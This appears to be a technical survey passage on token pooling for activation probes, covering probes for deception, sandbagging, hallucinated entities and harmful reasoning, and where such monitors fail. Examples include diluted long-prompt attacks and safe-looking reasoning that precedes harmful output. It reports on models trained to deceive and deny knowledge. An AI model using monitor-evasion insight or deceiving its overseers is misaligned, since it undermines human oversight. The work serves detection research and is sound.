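Suppose ten tokens in a text score 4 and all the others score 0. In a 50-token text, the mean score is 40/50 = 0.8. In a 1,000-token text with the same ten tokens, the mean score is 0.04. A threshold of 0.4 would flag the short text and miss the long one.

Attention weights delay this dilution but don't prevent it. If q·h_t is 5 at the ten relevant tokens and 0 elsewhere, each relevant token gets about 148 times the weight of an irrelevant one.

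| Tokens in the text | Mean | Attention | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 3.90 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 2.40 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00004 | 0.006 | 4 |

A lower threshold for long texts can't fully correct the mean, because real scores also contain noise. If each token's score varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the mean varies with a standard deviation of 1/√T. The signal is 40/T, so the ratio of signal to noise is 40/√T, which is 5.7 for 50 tokens, 1.3 for 1,000 and 0.04 for a million. The maximum is more prone to false positives on long texts, because every additional token is another chance for an irrelevant word to score highly.

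### The last token against the maximum and the mean

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares three of these designs on a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The truthfulness probes classified answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers, and the sentiment probes classified Yelp reviews. The table gives the AUROC at the last token and how much it changes with each alternative. An asterisk marks a change that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

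| Concept | Model | Last token | Change with maximum | Change with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.051* | −0.016* |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092* | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101* | −0.013* |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | −0.043* | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078* | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054* | +0.009 |

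Reading the last token was significantly better than averaging in eight of the 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. The paper suggests that averaging did not hurt performance on sentiment because reviewers express it throughout a review. The probes read only the first 120 words, so in longer reviews the last token was where the text was cut off, often not at closing punctuation. The last token still gave an AUROC of at least 0.968.

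The results for the maximum are harder to interpret because the two pooling methods used different directions. The researchers computed a new direction from averaged states for the mean, but applied the last-token direction to every token for the maximum. States in the middle of a text have a different average and spread from those at the last token, so a word there can score highly for reasons unrelated to truth. The researchers therefore conclude only that the last-token direction does not transfer to scoring every token, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found with truth probes trained on last tokens. A direction trained on all tokens might have done better, but the researchers did not test one. They tried taking the maximum score with a direction from averaged states, and it was never better than reading the last token.

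### Evidence at the end or throughout the text

The best design also depends on where the two classes of text differ. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained last-token, mean-pooled and attention probes for three behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested each probe on data unlike its training data.

One behaviour was recognising a high-stakes interaction, such as a request to assess the risk that a dam will fail. On real conversations, the probes that used every token did best:

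| Probe | AUROC on high-stakes conversations |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.774 |
| Attention | 0.755 |
| Difference-in-means, mean | 0.737 |
| Logistic regression and difference-in-means, last token | 0.686 and 0.687 |

This agrees with the earlier high-stakes study by McKenzie and colleagues. Bajwa and Poesio report that attention, softmax and mean probes gave the best results in that study, which used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while last-token probes did consistently poorly. McKenzie and colleagues argued that the label often depends on the whole conversation. Their attention probe reached an AUROC of about 0.96 on the same set of conversations, which Bajwa and Poesio suggest may be due to the larger model.

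For sycophancy, the order reversed. In each example, a professor states a false belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either echoes or corrects it. The replies share a template and usually differ only in the last content word. A difference-in-means probe at the last token did best, with an AUROC of 0.976 on familiar topics and 0.879 on arithmetic. The mean probes came last on both because they average the informative word with a dozen or so uninformative ones. The attention probe performed about as well as the last-token probes. All of these probes may simply detect agreement, because a reply that honestly agrees with a true claim also echoes the user. The researchers did not test for this.

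For deception probes, the method of finding the direction mattered as much as the choice of tokens. On the two test sets combined, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.722 with the mean over tokens and 0.571 with the last token, but a difference-in-means probe reached 0.696 with the last token. A poor result from one kind of probe therefore doesn't show that a token is uninformative.

"Last token" also has a narrower meaning here than in most earlier comparisons. Bajwa and Poesio excluded chat-template tokens, which made up 53% of the tokens in a high-stakes training example and diluted the average. Their last-token probe therefore never read the end-of-turn marker or the prompt-final token, where information about the whole conversation might have accumulated. They also chose the layers using a probe on averaged states, which slightly favours mean pooling.

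### Pooling the products of features

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) added a design that can detect whether two features occur at the same tokens. Suppose each feature is present (1) at half the tokens of a text and absent (0) at the rest. Each feature's average is 0.5 whether or not they occur together, but the average of their product is 0.5 if they always occur together and 0 if they never do.

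Covariance pooling computes many such averages. With two sets of k learned directions, l₁ to l_k and r₁ to r_k, it produces a grid of numbers:

C(i, j) = (1/T) Σ (l_i·h_t)(r_j·h_t)

A linear layer then turns the grid into one score. For the main model k was 64, which gives 4,096 numbers.

The researchers used these probes to predict whether a model's forecast of a news event would be right. The main model was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for forecasting, and they repeated the test on two general-purpose GLM models. The probes pooled over tokens from the prompt and some or all of the model's reasoning.

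Besides AUROC, they measured calibration, or whether forecasts with a stated confidence of 70% are right about 70% of the time. They sorted the N forecasts into groups by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |share correct in group g − average confidence in group g|

Here n_g is the number of forecasts in group g, and a score of 0 is perfect. The table compares each probe with the confidence the model stated in words.

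| Model | Probe | Probe AUROC | Stated confidence AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated confidence ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model, 8B | Covariance | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Mean | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Attention | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

On the forecasting model, the attention probes ranked forecasts about as well as the covariance probes but were persistently overconfident. Sarfati and colleagues did not adjust the probabilities afterwards, so a simple rescaling might have removed some of the overconfidence without changing the ranking.

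No single design was best throughout. A covariance probe had the highest AUROC on GLM-4.7-Flash, at 0.790, but the researchers chose the mean because it was more practical. On competition mathematics, they compared probes on validation data and chose a single token. A probe on the state just before the final answer had an AUROC of 0.894 for an ordinary Qwen3-8B model, compared with 0.752 for a confidence score based on the model's token probabilities.

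Pooling more text also did little to improve the ranking of forecasts. Probes that pooled only the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76, about the same as the covariance probe that also included the reasoning. Probes that read only the prompt mainly separate easy questions from hard ones. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the reasoning often contained a draft of the answer, so a probe that pooled the reasoning may have read the exact answer tokens before the official answer began.

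### What learned weights cost in training data

An attention probe has to learn which tokens to weight as well as what to detect, which may be difficult with few examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers, sometimes from a single positive example. They tested linear probes with mean, maximum, last-token and softmax pooling, as well as attention probes.

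Adding many negative examples usually helped when there were one to ten positive ones. For the five best probes, training with 1,750 negative examples instead of a balanced set raised the AUROC for spam by 0.045 on average. For dishonesty, 340 negative examples raised it by 0.055.

The attention probes were an exception on spam. Their AUROC was lower with unbalanced data, although with balanced data they often caught a large share of the spam at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the many negative examples overwhelm the attention probes. The researchers also gave the rare class extra weight when training the linear probes but describe no such weighting for the attention probes, so the result may be due to the training procedure as much as the extra parameters.

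Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, found that learned weights did much better than fixed pooling with thousands of labelled examples. Their probes pooled the tokens within each layer of Llama-3.2-3B, then pooled the layers. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines the share of toxic prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are toxic.

| Pooling method | Trained parameters | F1 on ToxicChat | F1 on ToxicChat after training on other data |
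|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (mean or maximum) | About 3,000 | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| One learned weight per token and layer | About 100,000 | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head self-attention | About 35 million | 84.5 | 72.9 |

The order was the same on two larger models. But each step changed how the probes combined layers as well as tokens, and the largest probe had more than 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, so we can't tell how much of the gains came from choosing better tokens. The largest probe also uses self-attention to exchange information between tokens before pooling, so it can compute things that no single hidden state contained.

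### Probes for prompts of a million tokens

When a probe is trained on short texts, the dilution problem may not appear until the probe is in use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts. For the tests on long prompts, they placed attack requests before, after or among large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

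Besides the mean and attention probes, they tested three designs that look for a strong signal in a small part of the text:

- The moving-average probe trains on the mean, then computes m_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 m_(t−1) from the token scores s_t and keeps the largest m_t. One isolated token that scores 4 among zeros gives only 2, but ten in a row give almost 4, however long the text is.
- MultiMax replaces each attention head's weighted average with its largest token score, and adds up the heads.
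- The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average in each window of ten tokens and keeps the largest.

For the rolling attention probe, the score of the window ending at token t is

r_t = Σ a_j (v·y_j) / Σ a_j, with j running over the last ten tokens

Here y_j is the hidden state after a small neural network has transformed it. Dividing by the window's own weights cancels the part of the softmax that depends on the rest of the text, so a million tokens of code elsewhere can't dilute the window's score.

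The researchers trained each design from 100 random starts and kept the version that did best on validation data. They also set each threshold on validation data, which contained only short prompts. The weighted error in the last column covers all nine tests.

| Design | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
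| Moving average, linear | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, scored with MultiMax | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| MultiMax in training and scoring | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

Two pairs of rows isolate the effect of aggregation, because each pair uses the same kind of probe and changes only the scoring. Replacing the mean with the moving average cut the share of missed attacks from 99% to under 2%, but raised the false alarm rate from 0.5% to almost 14%. Scoring an attention-trained probe with MultiMax caught every long attack but flagged nearly half of the harmless long prompts. The mean and attention rows are harder to compare, because only the attention probe transformed the states first.

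In Kramár and colleagues' results, attention probes flagged too few long prompts, missing 88% of attacks and raising no false alarms, as expected from dilution. They write instead that softmax weighting makes the probes flag too many.

The overall ranking also depends on the weight given to false alarms. The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. With that weighting, the mean probe does better overall than the moving average even though it misses nearly every long attack.

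The researchers selected rolling attention for further experiments. An automated search with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, found a design that performed similarly, with no statistically significant difference. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as either, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The choice of design matters less when a probe is used on texts that resemble its training texts. Ordinary attention probes performed very well on public datasets where this was the case.

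The selected probe solved the length problem but was still unreliable on other kinds of attack, missing 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

### Reading a concept's location from the weights

An attention probe's weights appear to show which tokens carry the concept. In one sycophantic reply from Bajwa and Poesio, the probe put 0.38 of its total weight on the answer token, which echoed the user's false belief. The paper's example replies have 12 or 14 probed tokens, so equal weighting would give each token about 0.08 or 0.07. This is good evidence that the probe drew heavily on the answer token, partly because the researchers built the replies to differ there.

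Without such independent knowledge, the weights are easy to misread. Token t adds the product of its weight and its value, a_t (v·h_t), to the score. A token with a weight of 0.38 and a value of 0 affects the score only by leaving less weight for the other tokens. A map of the products is therefore more informative than a map of the weights.

Even the products of weight and value can be arbitrary when several tokens carry the same information. If two tokens both have a value of 4, the score is 4 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9, so the split may depend on how training started. Comparing the weights from several random starts can reveal this. The multiple-instance method that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used to probe for truth has a similar ambiguity when it selects the highest-scoring tokens in a statement.

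Low weights can mislead too. The smaller learned design of Meyoyan and Del Corro limits each token's raw weight score to between −1 and 1 before the softmax, so no token can get more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. In a 100-token text, one token can receive at most 7.4 / (7.4 + 99), or about 7%. The design therefore spreads weight over the whole text even if all the relevant information is at one token.

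The best way to check learned pooling weights is to train separate probes at single tokens. Ács and colleagues did this for subwords. Their learned weights favoured the last subword, where single-token probes also did best on most grammatical tasks. A researcher can also remove the most heavily weighted token and retrain. If the AUROC barely changes, that token was only one of several the probe could have used. Neither check shows whether the model itself uses the state at that token; testing that requires patching.

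## Scoring every generated token and judging the whole response

A reply of several paragraphs can be right except for one date. A probe that scores every token can flag that date, even while the model is still writing. Training it requires a label for each token. Either annotators mark the words that are wrong, or the researcher gives every token the label of its whole response. Response labels take much less work to collect, but when a response's only error is short, they mislabel most of its tokens.

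### Token labels and response labels

If a false date takes up four tokens of a 200-token reply, token labels give four positive examples and 196 negative ones. A response label marks all 200 tokens as positive, and 196 of those labels are wrong. The hidden states before the date can't depend on it, so at most they reflect a risk that the model will make a mistake.

Now suppose half of the training replies contain such a date and half contain no error. The chance that an ordinary token comes from a reply with an error is

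196 / (196 + 200) ≈ 0.49

The tokens of the false date always have a positive label, so an ideal probe trained on response labels would score them 1 and ordinary words about 0.49, which is the correct ranking. A real probe may never learn to detect the date, because 98% of the tokens with a positive label are ordinary words. It can reduce its training loss more by learning anything that distinguishes the two groups of replies throughout, such as their topic. If replies about law contain more false dates than replies about cooking, legal vocabulary will get high scores even in correct sentences.

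Response labels suit properties that hold throughout a reply. For instance, if a system prompt tells the model to lie, every token of the reply comes after that instruction.

Multiple-instance learning, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used on short statements, is a compromise. Each response has one label, but the probe learns which tokens count. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) applied this idea to LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers. Max pooling had the highest average AUROC in all six combinations of model and length limit. With Mistral-Nemo, its lead over mean pooling was 8.1 points for answers of up to 256 tokens and 12.1 points for answers of up to 1,024. The lead would be expected to grow if mean pooling dilutes a few false words in a long answer, but the prompts and the share of wrong answers also differed between the two limits.

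### Hallucinated words and names

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) did an early study with token labels, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*. They had Llama 2 13B summarise news articles, continue conversations using a given fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. They counted anything the supplied text did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. Annotators marked the smallest span that would need changing. For example, one summary gave a forecast of "six to 11 hurricanes" where the article had "six to nine", so only "11" was wrong.

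Three people annotated each reply, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two of them had marked it. They agreed only moderately on whether a reply contained any hallucination, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.39 to 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers trained a linear probe on the state at each token, and another probe that used attention over all the states up to that token. On two of the three tasks, the probes located hallucinated spans at least as well as an expert annotator. The probes reached 95% of their peak performance as early as layer 4.

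But the probes transferred poorly from one task to another, and from errors people had inserted to errors the model made itself. The tasks were also easier than general fact-checking in one respect, because the prompt contained the source and the model could use attention to compare each word with it.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) gave models no source text and asked for long answers from memory. They labelled entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has clear boundaries in the text. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported or not. Each token in an entity took that entity's label, and tokens outside entities counted as negative.

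Even an entity span can be longer than the error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, so labelling the whole span as false repeats the problem of response labels on a smaller scale. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

loss = (1 − ω) × (weighted sum of token losses) + ω × (sum of span losses)

A span's loss depends only on its highest-scoring token, so the probe needs to score just one token high in a false entity but must score every token low in a supported one. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from all tokens and then concentrates on the most informative ones. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a softer form of span aggregation with a non-linear probe.

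Obeso and colleagues also trained probes together with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the hidden states the probe reads. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. The uncertainty baselines measure how unsure the model is about its words or their meaning.

| Dataset | Best uncertainty baseline, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, errors caught at 10% false positives |
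|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 95% |
| MATH (whole solutions) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 65% |

In the two rows for long answers, the false positive rate is per entity, so a reply with 20 correct entities would get two false flags on average. If the errors were independent, 88% of such replies would have at least one, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. The figures also exclude false alarms on words outside any entity, because the researchers scored only the annotated spans.

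Some apparent mistakes may be labelling errors. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their annotation system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Some false claims also contain no false entity. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" names a real person and a real city, and only the relation between them is wrong. In such cases, the annotation system sometimes marked a whole phrase.

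On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than probes trained on long ones, and adding more short answers to the training data did not close the gap. On short answers, probes trained on long answers trailed those trained on short ones by less than 0.05. A short answer has one span to judge, so short-answer training data includes little of the surrounding text where false alarms can occur.

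The probes also worked on text written by another model, with an AUROC usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of their score on their own model's text. They therefore can't depend entirely on traces of the process that generated the error. The model reading the text may have learned the fact, or its states may reflect which kinds of detail are often invented.

To test real-time use, the researchers stopped a reply and replaced it with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

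### Deception as a property of every token

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe its training data as pairs of examples in which the model gives the same true reply, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. In each pair, one system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Every token used for training is labeled honest or deceptive according to its system prompt.

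The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the reply, so the probe reads states from "The blue whale is the" but not from the word that would make the claim true or false. Because the remaining words are identical in both versions, the probe can only use the effect of the system prompt. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes the same choice of tokens. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe a narrower choice, in which they cut the last five words and train on the five tokens before the cut.

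To judge a new response, the probe scores each token and averages the scores. *Strategic Dishonesty* averages over the reasoning and the answer, while Cooney and colleagues leave the reasoning out. When the chain of thought is long, most of the tokens in the first average may be missing from the second.

According to Natarajan and colleagues, the original probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). It also sometimes flagged honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues retested the recipe on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets of the model's own responses. They also tried 23 pairs of system prompts about specific behaviours, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The last column gives the best pair for each dataset, which they chose after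 seeing the results.

| Test set | AUROC, general honest and deceptive prompts | AUROC, best specific prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (the prompt asks for lies) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

MASK tests whether a model stays truthful when it has an incentive to lie. On its known-facts set, the probe with general prompts usually gave honest responses higher scores than deceptive ones. Probes trained directly on each test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the states differ between honest and deceptive responses, but some of those differences may be specific to the dataset.

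Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes to see which design choices mattered. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of tokens explained 0.6%. The split was nearly the same for Llama 3.3 70B, at 71.0% and 0.3%. The token options included the first five, all but the last five, and the chat-template tokens alone. These results are consistent with the system prompt adding a signal to every token. They don't show that token choice is unimportant for finding a single lie in an otherwise honest reply, because the training data contained no such replies. The percentages also depend on the options tested, and the researchers varied the prompts much more than the tokens.

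A probe of this kind may detect the instruction rather than the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this with inserted responses that state no value and so contain no lie. Probes on the averaged states could still identify which instruction the model had received. Bajwa and Poesio illustrate the same ambiguity with a pair of replies that differ only in the system prompt. Any difference in a token's score between them comes from the context, so a high score doesn't mean the token itself is deceptive.

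Deception without an instruction is a harder test. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on response tokens from spontaneous deception averaged 0.953 accuracy on instructed deception, but probes trained on instructed deception averaged only 0.512 on spontaneous deception. The standard recipe trains on instructed deception, so its probes may have the same weakness, though these figures come from one layer and one random seed.

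Cooney and colleagues ran a larger test, partly on models they had trained to hide something. One model took the user to be a woman, as its written reasoning showed, and used this in translations, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. They compared the averaged deception probe with a probe at one token, the model's "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had just lied. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of lies and the share of honest replies that a detector classifies correctly. All figures are medians.

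| Probe | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over response tokens | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Yes" or "no" to the follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The two probes ranked the trained lies equally well, but the averaged probe's accuracy was near chance. If scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. Much of the difference in accuracy therefore seems to come from the threshold, which the researchers set using ordinary replies to everyday instructions.

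### A false alarm somewhere in a long response

Thresholds are especially difficult when one token is enough to flag a response. If a probe wrongly flags each clean token with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in T tokens is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

If a probe wrongly flags each token with probability p = 0.1%, it wrongly flags a response of T = 1,000 tokens with probability P = 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. It would wrongly flag 10% of 100-token responses and 98% of 4,000-token ones. To wrongly flag only 5% of 1,000-token responses, it could wrongly flag at most about one token in 20,000.

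In practice, errors on neighbouring tokens are correlated, because those tokens share most of their context. If the probe still flags 0.1% of clean tokens but its false alarms come in runs of ten, a clean 1,000-token response contains an average of 0.1 runs, so only about 10% of such responses have a false alarm. The per-token error rate is not enough to predict how many responses a probe will flag, so the threshold has to be set on whole responses.

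De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of normal validation responses had any alarm. For comparison, they calculated that random alarms would reach this 5% limit by flagging only about one token in 10,000.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses weaker errors. Averaging the scores reduces noise, but it also dilutes errors that span only a few tokens. Suppose clean tokens have independent scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a response has 1,000 tokens. The table compares three rules on two kinds of error, one that raises ten consecutive scores by 2 and one that raises a single score by 5. Each rule's threshold is set to flag 5% of clean responses.

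| Rule | Threshold | Responses caught, ten tokens raised by 2 | Responses caught, one token raised by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token score | 3.89 | 30% | 87% |
| Highest average in blocks of ten | 1.04 | Over 99% | 9% |
| Average of the whole response | 0.05 | 16% | 7% |

The block average works best when a block matches the length of the error. If the ten tokens with raised scores are split evenly between two blocks, the share caught drops to about 70%, which is a reason to use overlapping windows. The highest token score works better for a wrong digit in a date, while a window works better for a harmful passage of several sentences. Whole-response averages suit signals that are present throughout, as an instruction to deceive may be.

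Some detectors are trained with this preference for longer passages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) averages each probe's scores over a sliding window, so it flags harmful content only when the scores stay high over consecutive tokens. *CORTEX* (2026), a hallucination detector trained on token labels, models neighbouring tokens as likely to share a label and estimates each token's label from the scores of the whole sequence.

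The threshold also has to match the rule for judging responses. The 2025 deception probe judged a response by its average token score, but when Cooney and colleagues reproduced it, they found that the released code had set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores from a set of harmless responses. They instead averaged the scores within each response and took the 99th percentile of those averages. The share of deceptive responses caught on a role-playing test then fell from 96% to 73.2%.

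If the scores themselves didn't change, the corrected threshold must have been higher. This is surprising, since averages usually vary less than single scores. A few short responses with high averages could be the cause. Suppose 98 harmless responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 3. Only 0.05% of the tokens score 3, so the 99th percentile of the tokens is 0. But 2% of the responses average 3, so the 99th percentile of the responses is 3.

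### Alarms that come too late

A single verdict on a finished response also doesn't show when the probe flagged a problem. De Negri and colleagues studied replies in which the model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches the limit of 4,096 tokens. They trained linear probes on token labels that turned positive 256 tokens before the first loop, so that the probes would learn to predict loops before they started.

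| Model | AUROC for whole responses | First alarm before the loop | Random alarms, first alarm before the loop | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The AUROCs are nearly equal, but the Mistral probe usually gave its first alarm only after the loop had begun. Random scores also reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 when the researchers judged each response by its highest token score. If every token in two responses of n₁ and n₂ tokens gets a random score, the highest score is equally likely to be at any of the n₁ + n₂ tokens. The response of n₁ tokens therefore has the higher maximum with probability n₁ / (n₁ + n₂), which is 0.89 when n₁ is 4,096 and n₂ is 500.

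The early warnings may partly rely on position too. In Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a normal response would have ended. On prompts from new sources, the Llama probe's share of early alarms fell to 20%.

### Following a prediction through the reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, a probe can update its prediction at every token. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, call this sequence of predictions a probe trajectory. They tested probes on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each probe read the prompt and the chain of thought and predicted whether the final response would be harmful. Small neural networks transformed the model's internal states, and another learned layer combined the predictions from several of the model's layers.

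The researchers compared three ways of reading the text up to token t: the state at t alone, the average so far, and the largest value so far of each entry in the transformed vectors. Even with the third method, the trajectory can go down, because an increase in one entry can lower the final prediction.

With single tokens, the predicted probability changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. The running average was much smoother, but it also responded less and less. If m_t is the average after t tokens and s_t the newest score, then

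m_t = m_(t−1) + (s_t − m_(t−1)) / t

A score 4 points above the running average raises that average by 0.4 at token 10 and by 0.004 at token 1,000. The running average also retains the effect of earlier tokens. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), the running score passed the threshold once the model had processed an altered number, and then stayed above it. The curve alone can't show whether later states still carried information about the error, because every later average included the state at the altered number.

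Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared the three readings with four kinds of training data. These are the average AUROCs over the seven models.

| Training data | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled text inside a question about harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| The same, with responses only | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Labelled text in the usual chat format | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
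| The model's own prompts and reasoning | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The last token did worst for every model and every kind of data, but its deficit was only about 0.10 when the probe was trained on the model's own reasoning. In the other training data, the last token ended a different kind of text, so much of the larger deficit may come from applying the probe at an unfamiliar position.

The researchers then trained a second classifier on features of the trajectory, such as its trend, its peaks and the change where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins. This helped most where the original probe had failed. On the Aegis dataset, the probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of only 0.31, while the trajectory classifier reached 0.80 without training on Aegis and 0.93 with it. For Qwen3-4B, the probe already had an AUROC of 0.88, and the trajectory classifier reached 0.86 without training on Aegis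 and 0.93 with it.

Trajectories for harmful requests often started high and fell during the reasoning if the model went on to give a safe response. In 3% to 12% of cases, the written reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful. A hidden-state monitor would be most useful in these cases, since someone reading the reasoning would miss them. At a false positive rate of 5%, the original probe and the trajectory classifier each caught only about 40% of them, with no significant difference.

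### Three positions around an altered step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) looked at specific points in the reasoning. They took problems that Gemma 2 9B had solved correctly, altered one step of each solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the change, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. They used a probe to predict which of these would happen.

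The probe read one state before the altered step, one at it and one after it. The researchers joined the three vectors, which gave 3 × 3,584 = 10,752 numbers per layer, and compressed them to 128. Ablating any one position changed accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points. No single position was necessary, so the useful information seems to be spread over several tokens.

It is less clear what that information is. The model followed the altered step 3.9% of the time on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. In a broader analysis, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation the researchers could explain. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the type of problem, which it could probably read at any of the three tokens. The researchers kept versions of the same question together when they split the data, but this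 doesn't prevent the probe from learning to recognise the dataset.

The labels mattered much more than the positions. When Jia and Mu assigned labels with keyword rules, the probe was 99.9% accurate. When they used labels from a language model that judged each continuation, accuracy on the same hidden states fell to 75.0%. The keyword labels partly reflected which kind of alteration the researchers made. Repeating the position test within a single dataset, with problems of similar difficulty, would show whether information about the model's reaction is also spread across the three tokens.

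## Word identity, length and padding as false signals

A probe can score well by reading something that merely correlates with the label, such as a statement's last word or length. Mistakes in the code that picks the token can have the same effect.

### A full stop after the answer

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compares statements with and without a closing full stop. The statements come in pairs that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and the probe always reads the last token. Without the full stop, that token is "star" in one statement and "planet" in the other, so the probe can use the word itself. With the full stop, the last token is the same in both.

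A test at layer 0 can confirm this. The state there is only the token's embedding, so if every statement ends in the same full stop, every statement gets the same score and the AUROC is exactly 0.500. Without the full stop, the AUROC averaged 0.534 across six small models and ranged from 0.480 to 0.549.

An AUROC of 0.534 is only slightly above chance. Vicidomini estimates the sampling error of one such figure at about 0.022 with 250 pairs. Averaging over models may not reduce this error much if they were all tested on the same statements. The result is therefore weak evidence that the final words revealed the labels, but the choice of ending had a larger effect in the middle layers.

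### How many directions truth seems to need

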